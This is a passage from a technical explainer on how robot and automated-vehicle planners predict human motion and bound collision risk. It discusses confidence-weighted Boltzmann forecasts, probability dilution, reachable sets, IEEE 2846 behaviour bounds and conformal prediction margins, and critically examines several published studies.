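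At β = 0.05 the planner has very little confidence in its human model and predicts that people could do almost anything, so it should be slow and keep its distance. Fisac and colleagues expected this in the setting with a known goal, but the low-confidence quadcopter was about as fast there as the others. At the coffee spill, it surprisingly came closer to people than the quadcopter with the inferred β did, even though the paper illustrates that setting with an example in which low confidence leads to a large detour.

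### How more uncertainty can make a plan look safer

Spreading probability over a larger area leaves less of it in any one place, which eventually makes a fixed risk limit useless. Suppose a collision happens if a person is within one metre of the ego vehicle's planned position, and the forecast spreads the probability of her position evenly over a disc of radius r metres. If the planned position is well inside the disc, the single-step risk is the ratio of the two areas, π/(πr²) = 1/r². It is 25 percent at r = 2, 4 percent at r = 5 and 1 percent at r = 10. When r exceeds 10, a planner with a 1 percent limit will accept a path through any point of the disc, including the place where she is standing. With a 0.1 percent limit, the same happens when r exceeds about 32.

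Satellite operators estimate the probability that two objects will collide from tracking data that contain some error. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) shows that this probability first rises as the data get worse and then falls. Operators call the fall *probability dilution*. If the uncertainty in the distance at which two satellites will pass is ten times their combined size, the computed probability of a miss is always at least 99.5 percent, even when they are on a collision course.

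A lower threshold does not solve the problem. Balch and colleagues examined the threshold of a NASA group that classifies an encounter as high risk when the collision probability exceeds 0.00044. This threshold catches 91 percent of head-on collisions when the uncertainty is ten times the satellites' size, 65 percent when it is 20 times, and none when it is more than about 34 times.

This effect has been traced to a general theorem. For any true value of a quantity, there is a false claim about it to which a continuous probability distribution will almost certainly assign a high probability. The proof takes a small region around the true value. The claim that the value lies outside this region is false, but if the region is small enough, nearly all the probability lies outside it. An example is the claim that a pedestrian will not be within a metre of a point she is about to reach.

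Whether this is a defect depends on where the uncertainty comes from. If a child really runs about at random in a large yard, the chance that she is at a given spot is small, and a bigger yard makes it smaller. Balch and colleagues accept this reasoning for real randomness but not for ignorance, since two satellites already have definite orbits and worse radar does not move them apart. A Bayesian can answer that if forecasts are well calibrated over many encounters, a stated risk of 1 percent still means a collision in about one of every hundred, however vague the forecasts are. This answer depends on calibration, so it gives less support to a planner that has lowered β because its model failed. Nobody has fitted the probabilities in that wide fallback forecast to what people do when the model fails. Tolksdorf (2026) describes a similar situation for pedestrians whom the vehicle detects late,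 where high uncertainty can lead it to make wrong decisions about whether to intervene.

Dilution alone is unlikely to explain why the low-confidence quadcopter came closer. The room was 3.66 metres square. If the forecast spread its probability evenly over the whole room, 1 percent of that probability would cover a square 37 centimetres wide. The forbidden square around the person is already 30 centimetres wide, so every position would pass the test only if the tracking error bound were narrower than about 7 centimetres. The bound was probably wider, because it has to cover the worst case.

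The random walk is a more plausible cause. At β = 0.05, the forecast for a person crossing the room keeps most of its probability near her current position. The quadcopter avoids that area and may plan a path across her actual route. When she arrives, it cannot get away quickly, because it moves at 0.25 m/s in each direction and she walks at about 1 m/s. This is a conjecture, since Fisac and colleagues do not discuss the cause. One could test it by recording how much probability each forecast assigned to the place where the person ended up.

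Dilution is a smaller problem for cars in a lane than for pedestrians in open areas such as car parks and squares, because cars are long and a lane leaves them little room sideways. Two cars 4.5 metres long in the same lane overlap whenever their centres are within 4.5 metres of each other, so the standard deviation of a Gaussian forecast along the lane would have to reach about 360 metres before the collision risk fell below 1 percent everywhere.

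A planner can also check for dilution by computing the risk of driving to the person's most probable position, which for a smooth forecast is roughly the highest risk at any position. If that risk is below the limit, every position passes and the planner needs another rule. Balch and colleagues recommend drawing a region that contains each satellite with high confidence and moving a satellite whenever two regions overlap. More uncertainty then enlarges the regions and makes the operator more careful. Set-valued predictions of road users have the same advantage.

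### Several people at once

Risk calculations get much harder when several people are nearby, because their movements affect each other. In a 2019 workshop talk, Andrea Bajcsy illustrated this with a grid of 1,000 cells per dimension. Forecasting one person's position on a floor takes a million cells, and a joint forecast for two people takes a trillion.

Bajcsy and colleagues avoid the joint forecast. Their software predicts each person separately, as if the others were not there, and combines the risks as though they were independent:

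$$P(\text{collision with anyone})\approx 1-\prod_{i}(1-p_i).$$

Three people who each pose a risk of 0.5 percent together pose about 1.5 percent, so a planner with a 1 percent limit rejects a position that it would accept for any one of them. The filter on β is supposed to compensate for the missing interactions. When two people step around each other, neither walks straight to a goal, so confidence in both models falls and both forecasts widen. (The paper says that β rises during such interactions, which must be a slip, because higher β means less uncertainty.)

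They tested this with two quadcopters and two volunteers, who had to walk around each other to reach their goals. As expected, the forecasts widened when the people met, and one quadcopter waited for a person to pass. In a simulation of a 25 by 20 metre part of the Berkeley campus, five robots moved among ten pedestrians and all reached their goals within 98 seconds. The pedestrians avoided the robots and each other, and the prediction model did not include this behaviour. Neither test compared the method with an alternative, such as robots with a fixed β.

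The robots also avoided one another by planning in a fixed order of priority. The first robot plans without regard to the others and sends them its path and tracking error bound, the second plans around the first, and so on. This works for a fleet with a reliable radio link, but it does not help with human drivers, who send no plans.

Each person's forecast covered the next two seconds and took about 0.15 seconds to compute. Doing this for ten people one after the other would take 1.5 seconds, by which time most of the forecast period would have passed, though Bajcsy and colleagues note that the calculations can run in parallel. Speed matters because the planner relies on replanning to correct its optimistic risk estimates. Lu and colleagues calculate that when a person walks at 1.42 metres per second and a robot drives at 1.0, a 0.1-second delay can change the distance between them by about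 a quarter of a metre.

### The 2026 version on a graphics processor

At every step, the full calculation that Lu and colleagues set out to replace goes through every combination of action, goal and β for every state the person might be in. They instead simulate copies of the person, each of which draws one action from the Boltzmann model per step and moves. The software then makes a map by placing the copies on a grid and blurring them slightly to fill the gaps between them.

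The copies do not interact, so a graphics processor can move them all at the same time. A ten-step forecast therefore takes only about a millisecond longer than a two-step one, whereas on an ordinary processor the compiled program needs more than four times as long. The graphics processor helps only if the code is compiled for it. Uncompiled code took about three seconds on it, longer than any other version.

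Lu and colleagues tested two planners on a wheeled robot, using a camera fixed in the room. The first planner searches for a complete path to the goal ten times a second. With five people and 21 possible goals, it received forecasts 11 times a second, and the robot averaged 0.7 metres per second. The second planner tries many random variations of the robot's next four seconds of motion and blends the best ones, 30 times a second. With two people and eight goals, it received forecasts 45 times a second, and the robot drove at up to 1.1 metres per second. They report that the second planner reacted much faster to changes in the forecast. Forecasting speed therefore no longer limits how quickly the robot can respond.

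The planners limit collision risk less strictly than the earlier work did. They add a large penalty wherever the collision probability reaches 10 percent, ten times the limit that Fisac and colleagues use. When there are several people, the software takes the highest individual probability at each point of the map instead of using the product formula. If three people each have an 8 percent chance of being in the way, the planner uses 8 percent and accepts the position, although the product formula gives 22 percent. When the first planner finds no collision-free path in time, the robot keeps following its previous one, which was based on older forecasts. In a crowded room, this is most likely to happen when people have just started to do something new.

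Even with the looser limit, the robot was at first too cautious. The forecasts for several people filled most of the free floor, partly because the model predicted that people standing still might set off at any moment. Lu and colleagues changed the reward so that the model gives a person whom the camera detects as stationary practically no chance of moving fast. The robot could then get through, but the change gives up one of the Boltzmann model's main advantages, that it never rules out an action. Such a forecast misses a pedestrian who waits at the kerb and then runs, so the planner can respond only after she has started to move.

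## Predicting the set of places a person can reach

When a planner's confidence in its model of a person has dropped, the model's probabilities are a weak basis for planning. The planner can instead compute every place the person could reach and keep out of all of them. More uncertainty always enlarges this forbidden area, whereas it can make a probability map look safe by spreading the probability thinly. But the planner still has to assume which actions the person might take, and that assumption can be wrong too.

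### Computing the set

The *forward reachable set* at time τ contains every state a road user could occupy at that moment, given a set U of allowed actions. The *forward reachable tube* contains every state the road user could occupy at any moment up to τ. Suppose the ego vehicle will cross a point in one second, and a car on the side road needs at least three seconds to reach it. A planner that checks the reachable set for each moment lets the ego vehicle cross, but one that checks the three-second tube does not, because the tube does not include when the car could arrive.

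Engineers can compute both with the *Hamilton-Jacobi equation*. It describes a function V(τ, x) that is negative for states inside the set, zero on its edge and positive outside. (This V has nothing to do with the V for future rewards in the Boltzmann model.) It starts from a function l(x) that marks where the person is now:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \tau}+\max_{u\in U}\;\nabla V\cdot f(x,u)=0,\qquad V(0,x)=l(x).$$

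Here f(x, u) is the rate at which the state changes under action u, and ∇V points outward from the set. The equation moves each point on the edge outward at the highest speed that any allowed action can produce. For a tube, the software keeps the lowest value V has had so far at each state.

If a pedestrian can walk in any direction at up to one metre per second, and the sensors give her position to within 0.2 metres, the solution is V = |x| − 0.2 − τ. After three seconds, the set is therefore a disc with a radius of 3.2 metres. Unlike the Boltzmann forecast at β = 0, the set doesn't shrink if she changes direction more often, because it includes the places she can reach by walking straight.

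When the motion model is linear, the software can build the set one step at a time. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Planning for Autonomous Forced Merging* (2024) uses the rule

$$R_{i+1}=\big(A R_i\oplus B U\big)\cap X.$$

A moves the old set forward one step, B U adds the effect of every allowed action, and X removes impossible states, such as speeds above a maximum. The symbol ⊕ means adding every element of one set to every element of the other. The software then keeps only the positions and enlarges them by the vehicle's shape. Sets computed at separate moments leave gaps in between. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) closes these gaps by drawing a rectangle around each pair of consecutive sets.

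### Everything that is physically possible

The most cautious choice of U is every physically possible action. If a car can accelerate at up to 8 metres per second squared in any direction, the set of places it can reach after τ seconds is a disc centred on the point it would reach at constant velocity, with a radius of ½ · 8 · τ² metres. This slightly overstates what a real car can do. The radius is one metre after half a second, 16 metres after two seconds and 36 metres after three.

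Sets this wide are useful only over very short times. *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues, 2017) describes Volvo's City Safety, which computes where the driver's own car could be within the next 500 milliseconds and checks whether a detected object is in that set. The system works only below 35 miles per hour, because at higher speeds the set becomes too large and the system would interfere too often.

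A planner that plans several seconds ahead may find no acceptable plan. On a two-way road, an oncoming car that can accelerate sideways at 8 metres per second squared can move 3.5 metres across, into the ego vehicle's lane, in just under a second. Stopping doesn't help, because the oncoming car can also hit a stationary vehicle.

Pedestrians pose the same problem. Suppose one is standing two metres from the ego vehicle's path, and the vehicle must be able to stop before she reaches that path, braking at 4 metres per second squared without delay. The table uses three pedestrian top speeds from a list of published measurements in slides by IEEE (2022), the engineering association that sets standards in this field.

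| Assumed top speed | Time to cover two metres | Highest speed at which the ego vehicle can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 m/s, fastest walk in a laboratory study | 1.1 s | 4.4 m/s (16 km/h) |
| 4.6 m/s, fastest jaywalker in another study | 0.43 s | 1.7 m/s (6 km/h) |
| 12.4 m/s, fastest run on the list | 0.16 s | 0.65 m/s (2 km/h) |

City drivers routinely pass pedestrians at this distance at 50 kilometres per hour. To drive in the same traffic, a planner has to rule out some movements that people could physically make.

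### Actions that are legal

One way to shrink the set is to assume that people obey traffic rules. Matthias Althoff and Silvia Magdici introduced this approach for arbitrary road networks in 2016 and called it *set-based prediction*. The software computes the space that other cars could occupy and removes the parts that the rules forbid. The set predicted for an oncoming car is then confined to that car's side of the road, so the ego vehicle can drive.

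Removing illegal places from the predicted set must consider the route as well as the destination. Where overtaking is forbidden, a car behind a slow truck may legally be in its own lane ahead of the truck, but it can get there only by overtaking. If the software deletes only the illegal places, that stretch of lane stays in the set. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) compares this method with one that keeps only legal behavior, in a scene with a no-passing sign.

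Set-based prediction also covers people hidden from the ego vehicle's sensors. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) assumes that the space behind an obstacle holds a road user with unknown position and speed, and predicts everywhere that road user could go. In three simulated intersection scenes, a simple planner that used these sets avoided every collision and still kept moving.

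People break traffic rules, so a set limited to legal movements can leave out what they do. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) checked recorded traffic from Waymo's public dataset against two rules, the speed limit and the safe following distance. Drivers often broke both, and broke the distance rule by larger margins. The software can drop a rule for a driver once she breaks it, but this is too late for the first violation. If she runs a stop sign, she leaves the predicted set just when the ego vehicle most needs an accurate prediction.

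### Actions that are reasonably foreseeable

IEEE 2846, a standard that IEEE published in April 2022, asks developers to consider what other road users might *reasonably foreseeably* do, which it defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This includes some illegal behavior, such as a driver going against the signal at a junction, but excludes the most extreme behavior.

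The standard lists the quantities that a developer must bound in each of a set of common scenes. When the ego vehicle follows another car, the only quantity is how hard that car might brake. When a pedestrian crosses, the list includes her speed, how fast she can turn and her response time.

The bounds appear as symbols, and choosing their values is much harder. IEEE's slides from January 2022 give only two regulatory precedents. German rules allow a developer to assume that a vehicle in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s², about the limit of tyres on a dry road. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping treats any braking by the automated vehicle above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

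*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard leaves refinement to regulators and manufacturers. IEEE has since published a guide on choosing values, IEEE 3321-2024, and according to IEEE's working group page, an amendment to the standard is awaiting publication. The page also states that prediction errors are outside the standard's scope and that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) notes that two vehicles that both conform to the standard may still not be safe with each other.

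So a claim that a planner handles all reasonably foreseeable behavior means little until the developer gives the numbers and the evidence for them.

### Actions that appear in recorded data

Recorded traffic is the obvious source for these bounds. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, applied the IEEE method to almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, with 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. For each scene and type of road user, they took the largest recorded value as the bound. The hardest braking by a car in front of another was 2.0 metres per second squared.

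The campus drivers' hardest recorded braking, 2.0 metres per second squared, comes from three quiet hours and would be dangerous to use as a bound. Suppose the ego vehicle follows another car at 14 metres per second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared after half a second. If the car in front never brakes harder than 2.0, a gap of half a metre is enough. If it brakes at 10, the ego vehicle needs about 22 metres. The campus drivers braked as hard as they needed to on those days, which shows little about how hard they would brake in an emergency. A recorded maximum can also be too high. The fastest pedestrian crossing the road was recorded at 8.2 metres per second, which is either a sprint or a tracking error.

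Driggs-Campbell and colleagues compute the set directly from a driver's recorded paths. Their software finds the smallest area that contains a chosen share of the paths, dropping those whose removal shrinks the area most. They collected 1,000 lane changes from ten people in a simulator and tested the resulting sets on further driving, counting a new path as inside only if it never left the set.

| Share of recorded paths kept | Lane keeping: new paths inside | Lane keeping: area saved | Lane changing: new paths inside | Lane changing: area saved |
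|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 64% | 84% | 11% |
| 90% | 72% | 72% | 68% | 43% |
| 50% | 31% | 91% | 48% | 75% |

The area saved is relative to a generic reachable set for a car at that speed. When the set was built without a tenth of the recorded lane-keeping paths, 28 percent of new lane-keeping paths fell outside it. For lane changes, even the set built from every recorded path missed 16 percent of new paths, although it was only 11 percent smaller than the generic set. Driggs-Campbell and colleagues note that their method discards paths with extreme steering first, because these take up the most area. Those are also the paths a planner most needs to know about.

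Recent work estimates the allowed actions during the encounter. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) fits a small set of accelerations to what a vehicle has done so far, with no prior knowledge of the vehicle or the road, then computes where those accelerations could take it. (A zonotope is a symmetric shape that computers can add and stretch with little computation.) This keeps the sets small, but it assumes that the driver will keep behaving as before. If a car travelling at 14 metres per second has so far kept its acceleration within half a metre per second squared of zero, its predicted set three seconds ahead is a stretch of lane 4.5 metres long. If the driver then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the car stops more than 27 metres short of that stretch.

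### Actions that the model finds likely

The planner can also let its model of the person choose the allowed actions. Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, presented at a conference in 2020, allow every action whose probability under the current belief b is at least a threshold δ:

$$U(x,b)=\Big\{u:\;\sum_{\theta}b(\theta)\,P(u\mid x;\theta)\ge\delta\Big\}.$$

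All actions that pass the threshold are treated alike, whether the model gives them a probability of 0.2 or 0.8. Errors in these probabilities therefore do no harm unless they move an action across the threshold.

The belief itself changes when the person acts, so Bansal and colleagues make it part of the state. The set then contains combinations of where the person could be and what the planner would believe by then. The belief evolves according to

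$$\dot b(\theta)=\eta\,\big(b^{+}(\theta)-b(\theta)\big)+k\big(b(\theta)\big),$$

where b⁺ is the result of Bayes' rule after the action, η is the rate of observation, and k describes how a person's intentions drift.

With a threshold of 0.1, the predicted set for the yielding driver at first includes immediate acceleration, because its average probability over the three values of β is just above 0.1. After she has braked once, that probability is about 0.06, so the set no longer includes immediate acceleration. It still includes holding her speed, and if she did that, the planner's confidence would fall and the probability of accelerating would rise to about 0.14. The set therefore includes the path on which she holds her speed for half a second and then pulls out. A planner that kept its belief fixed at the current value would miss that path.

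### A walker between two goals

In Bansal and colleagues' main example, a robot expects a pedestrian to walk toward one of two goals. For each goal, the model predicts her direction as a Gaussian centered on the direction to that goal, with a standard deviation of 45 degrees. She instead walks straight between them, toward a third goal that the model doesn't include.

An ordinary Bayesian forecast works badly in this case. Suppose the goals are 45 degrees to her left and right. If she is walking to one of them with independent errors at each step, the standard deviation of her average error over ten steps is about 14 degrees. Straight ahead is then more than three standard deviations from either goal, so the forecast gives that position only about 1 percent of the probability of a position on the way to a goal. The planner therefore sends the robot through the middle, and in the simulation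 the robot hit her.

The set-based forecast treats each step separately. Walking straight ahead is moderately likely under both goals and doesn't shift the belief toward either, so with δ = 0.2 it stays allowed until both goals are more than 61 degrees to her side. The robot kept clear of her in simulation, and Bansal and colleagues repeated the demonstration with a small wheeled robot and a real person. They do not report how often it worked over many trials. The middle path is also a favorable case, because both modeled goals give it some probability. A walker who turned back would have been outside the set.

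They give a condition under which the set is certain to contain the person:

$$P(u\mid x;\theta^*)\ge\delta\;\Rightarrow\;\sum_\theta b(\theta)P(u\mid x;\theta)\ge\delta\quad\text{for every action } u,$$

where θ* describes what she is really doing. In words, any action that is likely in truth must also be likely according to the planner. If this holds, every place she can reach by actions that are likely in truth is inside the set. The planner cannot check the condition, since it doesn't know θ*.

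The condition as stated also covers only the current belief, but it has to hold for every belief the planner might reach along the way. Suppose a person moves at random, with a probability density of 0.159 per radian in every direction, and the planner is 95 percent sure of this. Its other hypothesis is that she walks straight, with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians. With δ = 0.15, every direction passes and the condition holds. If she then happens to walk straight for one full update, the belief that she moves at random falls to 43 percent, and the density of a sharp turn falls to 0.07, below δ. The set therefore leaves out the path on which she goes straight and then turns, although she can easily take it.

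Computation also limits the number of goals. The belief over two goals takes one extra dimension, and each further goal takes one more. Nakamura and Bansal put the practical limit of grid-based solvers at about six dimensions, which is enough for a two-dimensional position on the floor and five goals.

### How long recognition takes

The same equation can show how long the planner may need to recognize what a person is doing. Bansal and colleagues use the two hypotheses from the last example, that she walks straight or that she moves at random. The planner initially assigns a 90 percent probability to random movement, but she walks straight. It takes between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to assign a 90 percent probability to walking straight. The shorter time applies if she walks exactly straight, and the longer one if she always takes the least informative direction that is still likely for someone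 walking straight, with δ set to 0.3.

Bansal and colleagues give that direction as 15 degrees off course, but their formulas put it at about 13 degrees. At 15 degrees, the random hypothesis would explain her movement better, and the probability the planner assigns to her walking straight would never become high.

The times depend on the software as well as the walker. If L is how many times more likely her direction is under "walks straight" than under "moves at random", and she keeps to that direction, solving the belief equation gives

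$$T=\frac{\ln 9}{\eta}\cdot\frac{L+1}{L-1}.$$

L is about 25 for a perfectly straight walk and 1.9 for a walk that barely counts as likely, so the slow case takes about three times as long as the fast one, close to the reported ratio. Both times are inversely proportional to η, so doubling the observation rate halves them.

Bansal and colleagues propose that the robot guard against both hypotheses until the longest recognition time has passed, and then only against the one it has settled on. A car at 14 metres per second covers 157 metres in 11.2 seconds, so in most encounters it would have to guard against both throughout. The rule needs the longer of the two hypotheses' recognition times. The paper's formula takes the shorter, which must be a slip, because the introduction to the paper's first version takes the longer. If a person moves at random, there is no longest recognition time, because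 she may happen to walk straight for the whole encounter. If neither hypothesis is true, the planner can still settle on one of them in the same few seconds.

### A tube that follows the confidence estimate

A planner that estimates β while driving needs a new tube whenever β changes, and solving the Hamilton-Jacobi equation from scratch takes too long. Nakamura and Bansal solve it once, in advance, for every range of actions that might come up. They treat the limits on steering and acceleration as extra states that never change, so the solution contains a tube for each set of limits. During the drive, the software only looks up the tube for the current limits.

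Nakamura and Bansal count 14 dimensions in the problem: four for the car's motion, one for its starting speed, eight for the limits at the start and end of a three-second forecast, and presumably one for time. A grid with 100 points along each dimension would have 10²⁸ points. They use DeepReach, which trains a neural network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. Using the trained network to check for a collision takes 3.7 milliseconds on average.

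The limits come from the neural network that predicts the driver, with its variance divided by β as described earlier. Nakamura and Bansal keep only the central part of the widened Gaussian and cap the limits at 10 metres per second squared and 2 radians per second. They tested the method on two scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset with 1,000 scenes, choosing ones where the maneuvers are rare in the data and the predictor was likely to fail. In both, the ego vehicle approaches a junction at 21 metres per second and brakes if its path meets the tube, which they widen by 1.5 metres.

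In the first scene, a car at rest in the rightmost lane begins a U-turn. The predictor predicts that it will stay still or creep forward. As the car turns, confidence falls and the tube widens. The ego vehicle detects the conflict 52.5 metres before the stop line and stops in time, braking at 4.2 metres per second squared. Without the confidence estimate, the ego vehicle detects the conflict only 10.5 metres before the line. Even braking at 10 metres per second squared, it needs 22 metres to stop, so it comes to rest in the junction and collides with the turning car.

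In the second scene, a driver goes through a stop sign while the cars around hers remain stopped. The predictor uses the stopped cars as evidence that she will stay too, and its confidence collapses as soon as she moves. The detection distance is 47.8 metres in the text but 37.3 in the figure caption. The caption is probably wrong, because the text also reports that the ego vehicle braked at 4.61 metres per second squared for 4.55 seconds, which takes 47.8 metres. Without the confidence estimate, the detection distance is 5.8 metres and the cars collide.

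### What the tube guarantees

If the driver's steering and acceleration stay within the limits for three seconds, she stays inside the exact tube. The guarantee doesn't cover a driver who exceeds the limits, and they are surprisingly narrow. Nakamura and Bansal keep the central 7.5 percent of the Gaussian, which lies within 0.094 standard deviations of the mean. At the lowest confidence, β = 0.03, the standard deviation is 5.8 times as large, so the limits are ±0.54 times the network's original standard deviation.

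If a driver behaves exactly as the network predicts, steering and acceleration each stay within that range only 41 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are in range 17 percent of the time. At full confidence, this falls to less than 1 percent, and the tube is little more than the most likely path with a margin around it.

Such narrow limits can still give a useful tube, because the tube allows the driver to hold the most extreme action for the full three seconds, while real errors in both directions partly cancel. But they don't cover a driver who does something other than what the network predicts. Suppose the network predicts constant speed with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second squared. After three seconds, the widest tube reaches 1.2 metres beyond the forecast, but a driver who accelerates steadily at 2 metres per second squared is 9 metres beyond the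 forecast. The method works in the two scenes partly because the predictor updates its mean as the maneuver unfolds.

Two approximations weaken the guarantee further. The method interpolates the limits linearly between the start and end of the forecast, so the tube can miss a driver who is predicted to brake and then accelerate. A trained neural network computes the tube, and Nakamura and Bansal do not bound its errors.

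Nakamura and Bansal tuned the lowest β by hand on these two scenes, so the results are weak evidence about other traffic. They chose the 7.5 percent so that the tubes resembled those the predictor's developers had obtained by sampling. The scenes also don't show how often the ego vehicle would brake for cars that stay where they are. The ego vehicle covers 63 metres in three seconds, so a planner that assumed at every junction that any waiting car might pull out could have reacted at least as early. A confidence estimate is supposed to avoid that caution when the other drivers do wait, and whether it does would have to be measured in ordinary scenes.

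The software could cover 95 percent of the network's original distribution at the lowest confidence by keeping the central 27 percent of the widened Gaussian instead of 7.5 percent. The limits, and the edges of the tube along the lane, would then be 3.6 times as far apart. Nakamura and Bansal tried values up to 12.5 percent, which covers 64 percent of the original distribution, and they warn that high values may make the vehicle too cautious.

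## Setting the margin from measured prediction errors

Nakamura and Bansal chose by hand how much of their widened forecast to keep. An engineer can instead set the margin from data, by measuring how far earlier forecasts were from what people did. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for doing this. It uses only the predictor's errors, so it works with any predictor and needs no reward, β or explanation of why forecasts fail.

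### From past errors to a radius

The error is the distance between a person's forecast position and her real one. The engineer runs the predictor on K recorded encounters that were not in its training data and sorts the K errors by size. The radius around each new forecast is the p-th smallest error, with

$$p=\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta)\rceil,$$

where δ is the miss rate that the engineer accepts and the brackets mean rounding up. If p is larger than K, the radius is infinite.

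Suppose the engineer has 99 recordings of cars approaching a junction and wants the car to fall outside the margin around its one-second forecast at most 5 percent of the time. Then p is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 1.8 metres, the planner keeps clear of a disc of that radius around each forecast position. If a new encounter resembles the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and in 95 of them the disc contains the car. The argument depends only on the order of the errors, so it holds even if they do not follow a bell curve or the predictor is poor, although a poor predictor gets a larger radius.

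A planner needs the person to stay inside the disc at every time step. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) divides the accepted risk equally among the steps, because the chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the chances at each step. With a 5 percent risk and ten steps, each step gets 0.5 percent. The rule then needs at least 199 recordings, and with exactly 199 the radius at each step is the largest error recorded at that step.

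A single odd recording can therefore set the margin. With 199 recordings, if the largest error is 9 metres and the next largest is 3, the radius is 9 metres. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe this overshoot as a general weakness where large errors are sparse. They study an alternative that adds a distance to the measured quantile. This may avoid the overshoot, but the distance needed for a guarantee depends on properties of the unknown error distribution.

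The engineer can also record only the largest error in each encounter, over all ten steps. Nineteen recordings are then enough, but the same radius applies to every step and is usually too wide for the near future. Dividing each error by the typical error at its step reduces this problem.

### What 95 percent coverage means

The guarantee is

$$P\big(\lVert Y-\hat Y\rVert\le C\big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

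where Y is the person's position, Ŷ the forecast and C the radius. It holds if the recorded encounters and the new one are *exchangeable*, which means that every order in which they could have occurred is equally probable. Independent samples of the same traffic meet this condition.

The probability is an average over possible sets of recordings as well as over new encounters. Long and colleagues contrast it with the coverage for the engineer's own set, which is the share of new encounters whose error falls within the margin set from those recordings. If the margin is the 95th smallest of 99 errors, about 44 percent of possible sets give less than 95 percent coverage, and 2.5 percent give less than 90 percent. To be 99 percent sure of at least 95 percent coverage, the engineer has to set the margin to the largest of the 99 errors.

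The guarantee also holds only on average across people. Suppose 4 percent of the drivers at a junction fail to yield, and the radius contains 99 percent of those who yield but none of the others. Coverage is 0.96 × 0.99, or 95 percent, so the radius meets its target even though it fails for every driver who doesn't yield. Long and colleagues note that an exact guarantee for each situation is generally impossible without assumptions about the data.

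At another junction, where 20 percent of drivers fail to yield, the same radius covers only 79 percent. Lindemann and colleagues suggest a robust version of the method that makes the radius large enough for all traffic statistically close to the recordings. This works for small differences, but here 16 percent of the probability has moved from one kind of driver to another. A guarantee against every shift of that size would need 111 percent coverage in the original traffic, so only an infinite radius could provide the guarantee.

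*When Environments Shift* (2026) handles changes that the vehicle can observe, such as traffic density. A generative model learns how people's movements vary with density. During the drive, the software uses this model to generate synthetic movements for the current density and calculates the radius from them. The paper reports safe planning under several such changes in ORCA, a pedestrian simulator. But a vehicle can't observe in advance how many drivers at an unfamiliar junction will fail to yield.

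### Planning with a fixed radius

Lindemann and colleagues build the radii into a planner that replans at every step. They prove that the vehicle keeps its safety distance throughout the drive with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the planner finds an acceptable path at every step. The proof uses only the forecasts one step ahead. The theorem assumes that an acceptable path exists, but a car can need several seconds to stop, so whether one exists depends on the longer forecasts.

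The first test of the radii used three simulated pedestrians in ORCA, with 2,000 recordings for calibration. The pedestrians stayed inside the radii at all 20 steps in 498 of 500 test recordings, or 99.6 percent, compared with a target of 95 percent. Dividing the risk among steps makes the radii larger than necessary because errors at neighboring steps tend to occur together.

In the CARLA driving simulator, a car crossed a junction with four pedestrians and violated its safety distance in one of 100 runs. The researchers allowed a 5 percent risk of violation, but they divided it over 30 steps and each drive lasted 60 steps, so their reasoning only guarantees a risk of at most 10 percent. They also used the smallest of the radii measured at different times, and let the planner violate the margin, with a penalty, when it found no other path. The test pedestrians came from the same simulated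 scene as the calibration data, so the result does not show what happens when people behave differently from those in the data.

### When people react to the margin

The proof also assumes that the vehicle's actions do not change how people move. Lindemann and colleagues consider this approximately true for a car that drives cautiously. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, show how the assumption can fail. Suppose an engineer collects recordings with a planner that has no margin, then adds the margin. The vehicle drives differently, other road users respond, and the recordings no longer describe their behavior.

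Binny and Dixit deploy the new planner, record again, recalculate the margin and repeat. Suppose that driving with a margin of q metres produces errors that require a margin of 1 + 0.5q. Starting from zero, the margin becomes 1, 1.5 and 1.75 metres and settles at 2. With 1 + 1.2q, it would become 1, 2.2 and 3.6 metres and keep growing. They prove that the process settles when a change in the margin causes a smaller change in the next one, and they average old and new margins to steady it.

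They simulated vehicles crossing an open circle among other vehicles that planned and reacted. The table compares one calibration on 1,000 recordings with four rounds of 250 each, in which they also retrained the predictor. A run succeeds if the ego vehicle reaches its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

| Scene | Accepted miss rate | Misses, calibrated once | Misses, recalibrated | Success, calibrated once | Success, recalibrated |
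|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles | 15% | 0.3% | 4.1% | 90.5% | 97.0% |
| Three vehicles | 10% | 40.4% | 7.1% | 88.5% | 97.0% |

With two vehicles, the single calibration made the ego vehicle too cautious, and it sometimes deadlocked. The deadlocks are better evidence of excessive caution than the 0.3 percent miss rate, because the paper appears to count misses per prediction, while the 15 percent limit applies to whole encounters. With three vehicles that all used margins, the single calibration was far too optimistic. Recalibrating without retraining the predictor worked less well in this case, with an 11 percent miss rate, success in 87.5 percent of runs, and margins that began to change again after further rounds. All the other vehicles were copies of a planning program, so the study shows that reactions can invalidate a calibration but not how strongly human drivers react.

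### Adjusting the radius during the drive

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the assumption of exchangeable data and correct the radius after every observation. The software keeps a working miss rate α(t), takes the radius from past errors at that rate, and checks whether the next observation falls outside:

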